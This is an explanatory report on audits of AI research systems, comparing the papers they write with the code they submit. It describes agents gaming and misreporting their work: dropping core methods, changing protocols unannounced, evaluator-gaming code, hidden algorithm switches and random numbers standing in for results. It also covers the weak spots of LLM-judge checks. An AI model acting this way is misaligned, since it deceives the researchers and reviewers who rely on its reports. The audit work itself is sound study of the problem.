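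The detector missed between 85% and 98% of harmful prompts. Well-trained chatbots often refused in nearly the same words every time, which produced low entropy, and the detector treated low entropy as a sign of a safe prompt. After the first tests failed, the revision agent changed the project's question from whether semantic entropy works to why it fails, and rewrote the hypotheses to match. Some of the new hypotheses predicted a failure that had already appeared in the system's tests. That weakens them as predictions, but it doesn't make the paper's method differ from its code.

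Agents4Science (2025), a conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted 48 submissions, including this paper. Trehan and Chopra call it a borderline accept that passed a code audit. AS-1 was much easier to carry out than the other ideas. The agent had to sample answers and calculate statistics, with no network to train, so it could recover from errors without giving up the method.

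People were partly responsible for the paper's candour. Trehan and Chopra rate the project as 95% autonomous, but they chose the idea, gave extra prompts during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims. They also had to point out degenerate output and statistically insignificant results played down in the first draft.

### Remedies without a controlled test

The team changed its process as failures occurred. It had the agents prepare several hypotheses, so that one failed experiment would not end a project. It separated writing code from running it, with checks in between. A configuration file held the agreed hyperparameters, and the coding agent had to log its decisions after every session. More broadly, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* recommends adding technical detail gradually, verifying every stage, planning for failure and logging everything.

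These measures are sensible, but the team did not test them separately. It ran each idea once and kept no systematic record of which change had which effect. AS-1 used several of the improvements and was also the easiest project, so its success is weak evidence for any one of them. The configuration file was only a partial fix, because the agent sometimes ignored the standing instructions to use it.

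A later experiment, *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a test. Agents reproduced published machine learning work under a written contract that listed the required components, data and settings, with automatic checks of the code. The contract limits what the agent may change after a failure. If the program runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink the images. Waks and Glocker point out that the number of images processed at a time, or batch size, can affect how a model trains, so even this change needs care.

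Thirteen of 30 runs were free of shortcuts. In five, the agent dropped or replaced the core method, and in six it changed the experimental protocol without saying so. One agent was supposed to build a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. When the generator failed, the agent replaced it with a lookup for exact text matches, and the scores still came out right.

Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code the same requirements in written instructions, without their framework's checks. It scored 78 out of 100 for alignment with the original method, compared with 90 for the full framework. Removing the framework's check on the experiment's logic lowered the overall score from 44.2 to 38.7, while removing its check on the numbers lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The overall score combines several kinds of quality, so it doesn't show how many substitutions each check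 prevented.

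## AutoResearchClaw: a scheduling paper whose algorithm is not in its code

AutoResearchClaw produced a paper presenting STAR, an algorithm for ordering database transactions, but the accompanying code solves the problem in a different way. Meng and colleagues describe the case in Google's audit of 75 papers from five systems. Lossfunk's tree-search project had a similar mismatch, but Lossfunk ended the project before any agent wrote it up.

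### The scheduling problem

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit, such as a transfer between two bank accounts. Two transactions conflict if they use the same item of data, called a key, and at least one of them writes to it. One then has to wait for the other. The task is to find an order with a short makespan, the time until every transaction has finished.

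*Towards Optimal Transaction Scheduling* (Cheng, Kabcenell and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Each operation takes one unit of time, during which either any number of transactions can read a key or one can write to it. Transactions 1 and 3 read x and then write z, while transactions 2 and 4 read z and then write x. If they run in numerical order, each waits for the one before it, and the makespan is 8. If 1 and 3 go first, they can read x together, and 2 and 4 can later read z together, which reduces the makespan to 6.

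Finding the best order for a large batch is computationally infeasible, so Cheng and colleagues use a greedy rule. It starts with a random transaction, then repeatedly samples a few of the remaining ones and adds whichever lengthens the makespan least. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) gave AI systems the same problem, with five workloads of 500 transactions each, and used this rule as the human baseline. In the offline version of the problem, the program is given every read and write in advance.

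### Three mechanisms missing from the code

| Step | STAR in the paper | The code | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts | Bitwise operations on integers | Ordinary Python sets | Speed |
| Judging a possible order | Constant-time estimate of its cost | Full simulation at every iteration | Speed and algorithm |
| Placing transactions | Most contested ones at equal distances | Read-heavy keys grouped in sequence | Algorithm |

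An integer can represent a set of keys if each binary digit stands for one key. If x is 001, y is 010 and z is 100, a transaction that writes x and z becomes 101, and one that reads y and z becomes 110. The bitwise AND of the two keeps only the digits that are 1 in both, which gives 100, so the transactions conflict over z. Intersecting the Python sets {x, z} and {y, z} gives the same answer. The choice between integers and sets can affect the schedule only if the search has a time limit and a faster test lets it try more orders. Most papers could leave this detail out, but if a paper credits its method's speed to bitwise integers, the code has to use them.

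The cost estimate matters more. "Constant-time" means the estimate takes the same amount of work however long the schedule is, whereas a simulator has to play the schedule through. Suppose transaction A writes x, reads p and writes y, in that order. Transaction B starts by writing x, C starts by reading y, and each then has two operations on unrelated keys. A simple estimate that counts conflicts would rate B and C equally, because each conflicts with A over one key. A simulator would choose B, because B can start after one time unit and finish at time 4, while C has to wait for A's last operation and finishes at time 6.

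A good estimate would still be valuable. With 500 transactions and five candidates at each step, replaying the whole schedule for every candidate would mean simulating more than 600,000 transactions, compared with making 2,500 quick estimates. The offline algorithm in ADRS's *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a case study by the group behind the benchmark, takes even more computation because it tries each remaining transaction in every possible position. The code never tested a shortcut, though readers might well want to borrow STAR's.

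The placement rules differ more. For example, six transactions might each perform one operation on the same key, two of them writes and four reads. Placing the writes at equal distances gives write, read, read, write, read, read, with a makespan of 4. Grouping the reads, as the code does, gives four simultaneous reads followed by two writes, with a makespan of 3. But in an example from Cheng and colleagues, grouping similar transactions gives a makespan of 10 and alternating them gives 7. Which rule is better depends on the workload, so a good score for one is weak evidence about the other.

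This comparison rests on the auditors' reading of the paper and code. The auditors had built a competing system, and Meng and colleagues' project site has only that system's papers and code. Still, the auditors' description is specific enough that anyone with the AutoResearchClaw files could check it in minutes.

### A score that almost passed

The STAR paper reports a score of 3,311, where higher is better. The auditors reran the program and got a mean of 3,214, which is 97 points or about 3% lower. Their rule allowed a difference of 1% or three standard deviations of the repeated scores, whichever was larger, and STAR fell just outside that limit. It would have passed if the standard deviation had been slightly higher, at about 33 points, or if the rule had allowed a flat 5% difference.

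The narrow failure was also unrelated to the missing mechanisms. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences in the scheduling task to randomness, because the program does not fix its random seed and scores vary by 2–3%. With a fixed seed, the two scores might have matched exactly even though the paper described the wrong algorithm.

The score would not make a reader suspicious either. The rerun mean is 18% above the human baseline of 2,724.8, so the program works, but it is below the best runs of the other four systems, which scored between 3,906 and 4,311.

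### A writer that cannot see the code

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in 23 stages. In the first nine, the system surveys the literature and designs the experiments. It writes, runs and repairs the code in stages 10 to 13, analyses the results and decides whether to continue in stages 14 and 15, and produces the paper in stages 16 to 23.

The auditors blame this division for the mismatches, because the coding and writing phases share no description of the algorithm and the writer never sees the solver's logic. The writer is still instructed to produce a method section of 1,000 to 1,500 words. Even an accurate account of the original plan could misdescribe the final program, because stage 13 may have changed it.

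This explanation fits STAR well, but the auditors did not test it by giving the writer the code and comparing the results. Access to the code also does not guarantee an accurate description, since the AI Scientist's second version had access to its code when it wrote about a calibration method it had never run.

Meng and colleagues mention another cause. The benchmark expects a single file, but AutoResearchClaw plans programs with several. Five of its 15 solvers relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them, so a mechanism that seemed absent may have been in a missing file. Missing files can't explain the mismatch in STAR, whose solver ran and scored normally, and they could account for at most five of the system's 12 papers that failed the comparison of method and code.

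### Prompts, swapped variants and hidden switches

Meng and Pfister (2026) later wrote in *Science One Framework* that the systems they compared theirs with often described sophisticated algorithms when the code was a simple heuristic. One AutoResearchClaw paper claims to use "36 LLM prompting strategies". The task was to rearrange a table before a language model processes it row by row. The model can reuse earlier work when a row begins with the same text as the previous one. For example, if two rows list different films but both say "horror", putting the genre first gives them a shared beginning.

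The code does this with a fixed procedure and never calls a language model, so there are no prompting strategies. The auditors don't trace the source of the number 36. The benchmark's name for the task is "LLM-SQL", and a writer that knew the name but not the code might have assumed the experiments compared prompts.

The paper is about distributing language models across graphics processors, and it names "GRASP Without Symbiosis" as its final method. GRASP is a standard search method that builds a solution by choosing at random among the best few options at each step, and then tries to improve that solution. The submitted code runs a class named `SymbioticGRASPPacker`, so a reader who followed the paper would leave out the component that the program uses. The code contains all the pieces the paper describes, so a quick search for the paper's terms would not reveal the mismatch.

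Two papers on the cost of moving data between clouds each present one unified algorithm. Their code contains several, and it chooses between them by reading an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program. In simplified form:

```python
mode = os.environ.get("ABLATION", "full")
solve = SOLVERS[mode]
```

The papers do not mention the variables `CONDITION` and `ABLATION`. Someone who runs the program without setting them may run a different algorithm from the one that produced the reported score.

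Meng and colleagues label these switches "deceptive dummy code", which seems too harsh. A program that runs ablations needs some way to select a variant, and those are natural names for the setting. The switches are more likely to be leftover experiment code than an attempt to fool the evaluator. AutoResearchClaw's errors also don't always make its results look better. One of its papers reports 12.74 for code that scores 26.24, on a task where higher is better. Some other findings under the same label are harder to excuse. One program returned an empty column order while rearranging the table's values internally to raise its score, although the paper reported a score of 0.0 and attributed it to a fault in the connection to the evaluator.

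### What AutoResearchClaw does verify

AutoResearchClaw has serious safeguards, most of them against invented numbers. During the experiments, it builds a registry of every measured value, including the result for each seed. The writing agent can read this registry but cannot change it, and the system fills the paper's tables directly from it. After the draft is complete, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the matching experimental condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

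Liu and colleagues tested this by switching verification off on ten topics. The number of papers that reached their quality threshold rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that no run had produced. They found none in the papers they checked from the full system. The test was small and run by the developers themselves, but it suggests that the registry keeps such values out of papers. The system's citation checks also performed fairly well in Google's audit, which found three false references out of 196. All three were the same entry, copied from a faulty list supplied with the software.

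The registry can't check most of a method section, because sentences about how an algorithm works contain few measured values. It could confirm that a run scored 3,311, but not that the run used bitwise integers. It may also accept a number that the program did calculate but the paper mislabels. Another AutoResearchClaw paper, about a method called SCOR, reports a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program had calculated that number as an internal total, not as the benchmark score.

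The developers anticipated mislabelled algorithms. Their instructions for stage 10, when the system writes the code, require code labelled "Bayesian optimisation" to contain the parts that define that method, including a model of the results so far and a rule for choosing the next trial. They also forbid parameters that the program never uses. But the system describes the algorithm in the paper at least six stages later, and none of the later checks that Liu and colleagues describe compares that description with the program.

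Judges in their benchmark also read the code instead of trusting its labels. AutoResearchClaw scored 0.938 out of 1 for code development when it worked without human help. This score is compatible with the audit, because the judges mainly check whether the code contains the methods a topic requires, not whether a finished paper describes that code correctly. The benchmark and the audit also used different language models, and the audited version, from April 2026, came a month before the developers' paper and may have lacked some of the safeguards.

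Liu and colleagues acknowledge that verification is "necessary but not sufficient". In one of their runs, eight ways of testing a model all produced zeros. The numbers passed verification because they were real measurements, although they could not be used to answer the research question. A separate check detected that the conditions were identical, but the run continued.

The developers recommend that people stay responsible for a paper's final claims. In their most successful mode, a person steps in at six planned points: the literature, the hypotheses, the experimental design, the analysis, the draft and the final quality check. None of these falls in stages 10 to 13, so a person reviewing the STAR draft would have had to go back to the code to discover that its three mechanisms were missing.

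## Google's audit of 75 papers from five systems

STAR is one of 75 papers that Meng and colleagues audited in May 2026. Most of the mismatches described so far come from papers that someone had singled out, so they don't show how common the problem is. The auditors had five systems work on the same tasks and applied one rule to every paper, so they could count how many had mismatches.

### How the audit worked

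The tasks come from ADRS, the benchmark that includes the transaction scheduling problem. Each task asks for a program that makes a computer system faster or cheaper, and a fixed evaluator scores the program. Besides scheduling transactions, the systems had to:

- place several language models on a group of graphics processors (Prism)
- spread the work of one large language model over many processors (EPLB)
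- copy data between clouds at low cost (Cloudcast)
- rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work (LLM-SQL)

Each system attempted five tasks three times each, producing 15 papers. DeepScientist is a single agent with separate instructions for coding and writing. AI-Researcher divides the literature survey, coding and writing among several agents. The others were AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw and the auditors' own system, ScientistOne. All five used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the code and the papers.

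The auditors restarted runs that crashed for technical reasons, such as reaching a limit on requests to the model, and 16 of the 75 needed at least one restart. They never restarted a run to get a better score. The papers are therefore fairly typical of what the systems produce, unlike the three that the AI Scientist's developers chose for a workshop.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the LLM judge that compared each method section with the submitted program. The auditors repeated the comparison several times for each paper and took the majority verdict. A paper failed only if its code implemented a fundamentally different algorithm from the one it described.

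### More than half of the outside papers failed

| System | Papers that match their code | Findings: different algorithm | Findings: missing or broken component | Findings: deceptive code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 | 15 | 23 | 9 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 15 | not classified | not classified | not classified |
| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
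| ScientistOne | 14 of 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the five systems wrote 45 papers, of which 25 (56%) failed the check. This is the most useful figure. It leaves out ScientistOne because it is the auditors' own system, and AI Scientist-v2 because of a fault in the audit, described below.

If the 45 papers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate of 56% would be about 41% to 69%. The real uncertainty is larger because the papers come from only three systems and five tasks. Failure rates also differed widely between systems, at 80% for AutoResearchClaw, 67% for DeepScientist and 20% for AI-Researcher, so another choice of systems could easily have given an overall rate of 30% or 70%.

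Readers could not have told the good papers from the bad by their writing. An automated reviewer gave papers from DeepScientist and AI-Researcher the same average clarity score, 3.1 out of 4. Rerunning the code would not have helped much either, since DeepScientist's reported scores were reproducible in 11 of 12 papers.

### What the 95 findings cover

The auditors sorted 95 mismatches from 25 papers into three categories. (This set of 25 differs from the earlier one because it includes ScientistOne's one failed paper and omits a DeepScientist paper that the auditors could not classify.) They found 49 missing or broken components in 19 papers, 37 cases in 15 papers where the code used a different class of algorithm from the one described, and 9 pieces of "deceptive" code in 5 papers.

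These numbers don't fit the stated rule very well. At most 20 papers had a different algorithm or deceptive code, so at least five failed with nothing worse than missing or broken components. Failing a paper for that can be fair. STAR's missing cost estimate is in this category, and without its three mechanisms the program is no longer STAR. But the judge had to decide how much of a method can be missing before the rest counts as a different algorithm, and another judge might decide differently.

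A stricter count would include only the papers whose code implements a different class of algorithm from the one they describe. That is 14 of the 45 outside papers, or 15 if the unclassified paper belongs in this group, so about a third.

All nine deceptive findings come from AutoResearchClaw. Four concern its hidden switches between algorithms, and the other five concern code that raises the evaluator's score without solving the task. Writing such code is a serious fault, but it differs from misdescribing an algorithm because a paper could still describe the code accurately.

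### DeepScientist: 27 generations and a memory safeguard

One DeepScientist paper is about load balancing for "mixture-of-experts" language models (EPLB). These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Some experts are used much more than others, so a load balancer copies the busiest ones and spreads the copies across processors so that none is overloaded.

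The paper describes an "LLM-driven evolutionary search over 27 generations". In such a search, a language model proposes variations on an algorithm, keeps the better ones and varies them again. The submitted code is a load balancer that places the experts by fixed rules, with no generations and no calls to a language model.

The discrepancy may be innocent, because the paper may be describing how DeepScientist arrived at the load balancer. DeepScientist is itself a language model that writes a program, sees its score and tries again. The number is some evidence against this explanation, since the auditors allowed at most 20 rounds per task. Comparing the method section with the final program cannot show whether the explanation is right, because the program does not record how the agent developed it. Anyone citing the paper as evidence for evolutionary search would need that record.

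A DeepScientist paper on Prism describes safeguards with a memory threshold of 2.0 GB, but its code has only a trivial overflow check. If the threshold was meant to keep 2 GB free on an 80 GB processor, a set of models that takes up 79 GB would violate it but pass an overflow check. Language models need extra memory while they handle long requests, so the missing margin could cause crashes in real use even if the benchmark never tests for it.

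The third example is less clear-cut. In a paper on LLM-SQL, DeepScientist describes recursive partitioning, while the code groups the rows only once. For a table of films, the recursive method might group the rows by genre, then group the horror films by director and the comedies by studio, and continue within each group. The code would stop after grouping by genre. The auditors count this as a different class of algorithm, but it could equally be described as an incomplete implementation.

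### AI-Researcher: fewer failures of the same kind

AI-Researcher's three failed papers account for 12 findings. One is the substitution of simulated annealing for iterated local search, in a paper on Prism. Both methods improve a solution by small changes and both need a way to avoid getting stuck. Iterated local search accepts improvements until none is left, then makes a larger random change and starts improving again. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse, with probability

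P = e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is how much worse the new solution is and T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. With Δ = 1, the program accepts the change 61% of the time at T = 2 but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. Someone who reimplemented the paper would spend their time tuning the size of the random change, while the result actually depended on how fast T fell.

In another finding on Prism, the text describes starting the search from K different sequences, but the code makes a single pass that always gives the same answer.

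A Cloudcast paper has a mismatch similar to the invented λ = 0 example. The program splits the data into parts and chooses a route for each. According to the paper, it penalizes links already in use, so that later parts take other routes. Suppose route A costs 10, route B costs 11 and the penalty is 2. The first part takes A, which then counts as 12, so the second part takes B. In the code, every part gets the same route, so the penalty has no effect. The evaluator might not lower the score for this, because sending everything by the cheapest route may be a good way to save money.

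AI-Researcher uses separate agents for coding and writing, and 12 of its 15 papers match their code. DeepScientist uses one agent for both, and only five of its papers match. These results complicate the auditors' explanation for AutoResearchClaw's failures, which they blame on separating coding from writing. What the agent reads before it writes probably matters more than the number of agents. DeepScientist, for example, had tools for looking up references but never used them in any of its 15 logged writing sessions.

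### One phrase, two systems

Oddly, the auditors attribute a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver", a term for software that combines a neural network with explicit rules, to two different systems on the same task, Cloudcast. In one place, they say ScientistOne's only failed paper described such a solver, though its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Elsewhere, they attribute the solver to AI-Researcher, again with conventional routing code. In their summary for Google's research blog, Meng and Pfister mention the phrase only as an example of what the competing systems wrote.

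Both attributions could be correct, because the two systems used the same language model on the same problem and might have produced the same phrase. Otherwise one of them is a mistake. The project site of Meng and colleagues offers 21 ScientistOne papers with their code, so an outsider may be able to check the ScientistOne attribution. The confusion affects at most one paper per system, but it is a reason to publish the other systems' files as well.

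### Why the AI Scientist-v2 figure should be set aside

AI Scientist-v2 asks a language model to choose its best program, and the score is only one of the criteria. The auditors wanted the program with the highest score, so they added their own selection step. The writing stage still used the language model's choice, which was a different algorithm from the auditors' selection in all 15 runs. The auditors later fixed the problem but did not have the papers rewritten.

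The audit may therefore have compared each paper with a program other than the one it describes. The submitted files also contained tuning loops and other experiment code, which the judge counted as mismatches. Meng and colleagues advise readers to leave AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons on this check. However, the note on their project site gives only the extra code as the reason and attributes it to the system's design, although the auditors carried out the selection step themselves.

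The mistake does provide an accidental test of the judge. If every paper was paired with the wrong algorithm, all 15 should have failed, yet five passed. In those runs, the two versions may have been similar enough for a general description to fit either, since both came from the same search. The judge may also have missed some real differences.

### How reliable is the judge?

People reviewed every failure from the audit's other three checks and removed a few false alarms, but they reviewed only a sample for the comparison of method and code. The auditors don't give the sample's size or say how often the reviewers agreed with the judge, and the published rates for this comparison are based on the judge's uncorrected votes.

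The best independent evidence on the judge's accuracy comes from Baumgärtner and Gurevych. In their test, the audit's judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 46.7% of the known discrepancies, tying with one other model for first place. They did not measure how many of its reports were false alarms, but they checked a sample of reports from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by hand and found 94% to be correct. This suggests that most of the failures the audit reported are real and that it missed others.

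The audit should be easier than their test in some ways. All the models were best at noticing steps that the code leaves out, which is the audit's largest category. They did worse on long inputs, and a benchmark solver is usually much shorter than a research project's full code. The judge also only had to notice that the algorithm was different, not list every discrepancy. The 46.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of misaligned papers the audit caught.

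Majority voting helps only with mismatches that the judge usually notices. Suppose there are five independent votes and the judge notices a particular mismatch with probability p. The chance of a majority is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, this is 94%. For p = 0.3, it is only 16%, so a single reading would catch the mismatch nearly twice as often as the vote.

The audit's check for rule-breaking code also relied on majority votes by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those votes varied even when systems used the same trick. On LLM-SQL, three systems independently found that moving values between columns raised the score. Only AI-Researcher's paper counted as a violation, with at least three of five votes against it, while DeepScientist's received two and ScientistOne's received one. The same check cleared all 15 AutoResearchClaw papers, although the method-code check reported score-raising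 tricks in three of them.

More votes from the same judge would not remove a consistent bias. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, with a different model and different software, re-grade 30 submissions to another benchmark. Where they could compare repeated gradings, each judge agreed with itself on at least 93% of individual criteria. But the second judge passed 12 submissions on research integrity, while the first passed six. Both judges gave the same ranking when agents were grouped by the company or type of developer behind their models. If that carries over to Google's audit, AI-Researcher probably did describe its code better than AutoResearchClaw, but the 56% figure could have been quite different with another judge.

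Using one model as both author and judge is another risk. Language models sometimes favour their own output, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that this inflated one result in their own test. In Google's audit, every system used the same model, so such a bias would not obviously favour any one of them, but it could make all of them look better. If Gemini misread a piece of code when writing a paper, it might misread it the same way when judging.

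### The auditors' own system came first

Google designed ScientistOne to pass checks like these, and the system compares its draft with the evidence before finishing a paper. This doesn't invalidate its result of 14 out of 15, but its developers had been working towards something close to what the audit tested, and the other systems' developers had no opportunity to do the same.

Its lead over AI-Researcher is also only two papers, with four failures in 30 papers between them. If both systems were equally likely to fail, a split of three to one or more uneven would occur about 60% of the time. The lead over AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist is far too large to be explained by chance.

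None of the four competing systems was designed for these tasks, and the auditors acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from them. The changes they had to make were uneven:

- **DeepScientist** needed new prompts but no changes to its source code.
- **AutoResearchClaw** needed two small patches, and the auditors raised its limit on rounds of improvement from 3 to 20.
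- **AI Scientist-v2** needed new or modified code in 16 files. It was built for training neural networks and at first kept doing so, whatever the task.
- **AI-Researcher** needed patches to 19 files.

The patching itself is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatches. AI-Researcher was modified most heavily and DeepScientist least, but AI-Researcher did best of the four and AutoResearchClaw, with two small patches, did worst. A poor fit between a system and its tasks could still matter, as it did for AutoResearchClaw's multi-file programs.

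### The rates moved between versions

An undated abstract of another version of the audit, *Scientist One*, gives much lower figures. That version covers 60 papers from four systems. No competing system had more than two matching papers out of 15, and Google's own system had seven.

In the 75-paper version, Google's system has 14 and even the worst competitor has three. The abstract doesn't name the competitors, but if they are among the four in the larger audit, all of them improved. A better paper writer at Google could explain the rise in Google's score but not in the others. The auditors may have generated new papers, changed the underlying model or relaxed the judge's rule, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to tell. Whatever the cause, the headline rate can double between versions of the study, so it needs a wide margin of error.

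In September 2026, a Google team that included several of the auditors used the same checks on a newer system. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports running the system on problems from recent conference papers, with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 as the language models. Before any repair of the method sections, 38 of 49 papers matched their code and 11 (22%) did not. The system then compared each paper with its code and corrected the text, after which all 49 matched. The repair step makes much the same comparison as the audit, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The score before repair is more informative about what the system writes without correction.

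## Agents4Science and FabScore: AI-written conference submissions checked against their code

Google's auditors generated their 75 papers themselves, on five benchmark tasks. Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author, instead received papers on topics of all kinds that people thought good enough to submit. The conference used a coding agent to audit submitted code. Chen and colleagues later used a tool called FabScore to check 54 of the submissions and 90 papers from three AI research systems.

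### How the conference chose its papers

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and turned away 62 as incomplete. That leaves 253, although *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* and Scimex's *Expert Reaction* both give 254. Three language models scored each paper from 1 to 6. A human expert then read the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organizers accepted 48 after considering both the AI and human reviews.

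Authors had to disclose how much of each stage AI had done. Only 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers reported at least 95% AI involvement at every stage, so either a person or an agent could have introduced a mismatch between paper and code. The conference rules, set out in Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*, provided no rebuttal or revision stage, so authors had no formal chance to explain or correct a mismatch.

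### What the code audits contain

Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, a table of all submissions on the conference website, has a column for the result of an "agentic audit" of each paper's code. Claude Code, which also wrote Lossfunk's programs, did the audits and usually rated the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Its reports typically cover whether the code is complete, whether the program calculates its results or has them hard-coded, whether the implementation matches the paper, and whether someone else could run it.

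Submission 53, a survey of 280 simulated respondents, received a low severity rating. According to Agents4Science's *Audit Summary*, its code reproduces the paper's main statistic, F = 78.68, but doesn't sort the written answers into themes or calculate the reported effect sizes. The authors could easily have done both elsewhere. Submission 291 received a critical rating in its *Audit Summary* because the authors supplied data files but no executable code.

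It is unclear how much the audits influenced acceptance. Trehan and Chopra report that their accepted jailbreak paper passed one. Bianchi and colleagues describe automated checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, but they don't mention a code audit. One paper with a critical rating became a spotlight presentation, but its audit is dated 14 October 2025, eight days before the conference, so the organizers may already have made their decision.

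### Random numbers in place of calculations

That spotlight paper, which Agents4Science lists as *LLM-Driven Discovery of High-Entropy Catalysts*, uses a language model to propose new metal alloys. It reports screening them with density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. It also reports that 82% of the candidates passed a test of stability, having an energy no more than 0.05 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable mixture of the same elements.

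Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) documents that the submitted program can write input files for DFT software but never runs the calculations. One function returns a random number between 0 and 0.2 as the energy difference. Another draws a random number between −0.05 and 0.15 and sets it to zero if it is negative. The program substitutes these numbers for calculated results, and a comment in the code labels the output "Mock DFT results for demonstration".

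The random numbers do not explain the reported 82% either. On average, 25% of candidates would pass the stability test with the first function and 50% with the second. With more than 250 candidates, neither would plausibly give 82%. The number must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a program the authors did not submit. The auditor recommended asking them for the original code and the DFT output.

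Some of the auditor's other evidence is poor. It took values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, but Python routinely prints calculated numbers that way. It also concluded that the program had never run, because the line that loads NumPy is at the bottom of the file. But when the file is run directly, that line runs before the program calls the function that needs NumPy. The case against the paper holds without this evidence, but these mistakes are a reason for a person to check an audit before acting on it.

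Submission 325, also accepted, proposes a system for supervising AI agents. When a checker is unsure about a question, it delegates parts of the question to further checkers. According to Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* (2024), the checkers in the code are stand-ins. One should be a language model that judges whether a statement follows from the evidence. In simplified form, the code does this instead:

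```python
words = ["true", "correct", "valid"]
score = 0.7 if any(w in claim.lower() for w in words) else 0.3
score += random.uniform(-0.2, 0.2)
```

The claim "this answer is incorrect" gets the higher score because "incorrect" contains "correct". The paper's experiments use two or three levels of delegation, but the depth is zero in every episode of the saved demonstration results. So the component that distinguishes the method never took effect. Accuracy was 76.7% in the demonstration and 95% in the paper.

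Claude Code gave this submission only a medium rating, because the program was complete and its README file stated that the checkers were mock versions. That rating is reasonable for the software, but the paper misleads readers about what the code does as badly as the catalyst paper does. The ratings also cover faults that have little to do with gaps between paper and code. For example, Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, an accepted paper on investing in office buildings, lists a bug in the evaluation code and missing output files among the reasons for a high rating.

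The audits are inconsistent in smaller ways too. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Reports* for submissions 197 (2024) and 157 (2024) carry the wrong year, as does the audit of submission 325. The audit of submission 157 also uses a rating that no other audit uses, "medium-high concern". Each summary has a true-or-false entry for "agent reproducibility", whose meaning varies between audits. Submission 53 received "true" because it documented the AI agents it studied, while submission 325 received "false" because it did not document which AI tools had written its code. So counting the ratings would not give a meaningful rate of mismatches.

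### How FabScore checks a paper

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to apply one procedure to every paper. A coding agent works through four stages:

1. It lists the reported results: each number in the tables, each figure, and each numerical result in the text. It leaves out settings such as learning rates, vague statements such as "significant improvement", and repeats.
2. It reads the paper and the code and looks for conflicts. This static analysis settles some results at once. A saved image of a graph does not count as support unless the agent also finds the data behind it.
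3. It runs the code for results that are still open, using the smallest useful command. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate the file with the project's own scripts.
4. It gives each result one of six verdicts.

The agent marks a result "verified" if the code or its output supports it. Data fabrication means that mock data was used in place of real data, experiment fabrication means that the described procedure conflicts with the code, and result fabrication means that the numbers contradict the logs or a rerun. If more than one kind applies, the agent records only the first in that order. The verdicts "no code files" and "insufficient evidence" mean that the agent could not check the result.

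### Submission 220: a success rate drawn around 0.85

One of the accepted papers shows what experiment fabrication can look like. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, propose a way for a person and an AI agent to adapt to each other, called BiCA. In the main experiment, the agent moves through an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles but sees only the nine squares around it. Its partner, a program that stands in for a person, sees the whole map. The two exchange short messages, and an episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 80 steps. The paper defines the success rate over N episodes as

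SR = (1/N) × Σ I[successᵢ]

where I is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails. It reports 85.5 ± 4.5% for BiCA and 70.3 ± 5.7% for a baseline in which only the agent adapts.

Chen and colleagues found that the evaluation script does not count episodes. It sets a base success rate of 0.85 and draws random values from a bell curve around it. In simplified form:

```python
base_success = 0.85
success_rate = np.random.normal(base_success, spread)
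```

An agent that never reached the goal would still score about 85%. Rerunning the script would give a similar score, or the same one with a fixed seed, which would appear to confirm the result. The paper also reports a significant difference from the baseline (p < 0.001). If the baseline's score came from the same kind of draw around a lower number, the test would show only that the two hard-coded numbers were different.

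The paper contains a strong hint of the problem. Its ablations change one part of BiCA at a time, and the 15 variants have success rates of 3% to 16%. It's hard to see how every small change, including opposite changes to the same setting, could bring the success rate down from 85.5%. The variants also took 72 to 79 steps on average, close to the limit of 80, compared with 54 in the main experiment.

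The ablation figures may come from real runs. According to the appendix, each variant ran for 500 episodes, so each rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. But all 15 are multiples of 1/32 after rounding, as if the program had counted one to five successes in 32 episodes. If so, BiCA's variants reached the goal about 9% of the time, and the samples were too small to support the paper's ranking of the variants. The paper names a high "temperature" setting as the best for success, but the low-temperature variant and two others have the same score.

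This evidence does not show how the fixed number got into the script. It may have been a placeholder that an agent wrote before the real evaluation worked. Li and Song state that people reviewed, debugged and validated all the code. If so, human review missed the fixed number too. FabScore's human evaluation of 30 papers did not include submission 220, but the ablations make the finding credible.

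This substitution is in the evaluation. The program may well implement BiCA's networks and training rules as described, so Google's comparison of the method section with the algorithm might have passed it. FabScore therefore defines a mismatch more broadly than Google does.

### Results for 144 papers

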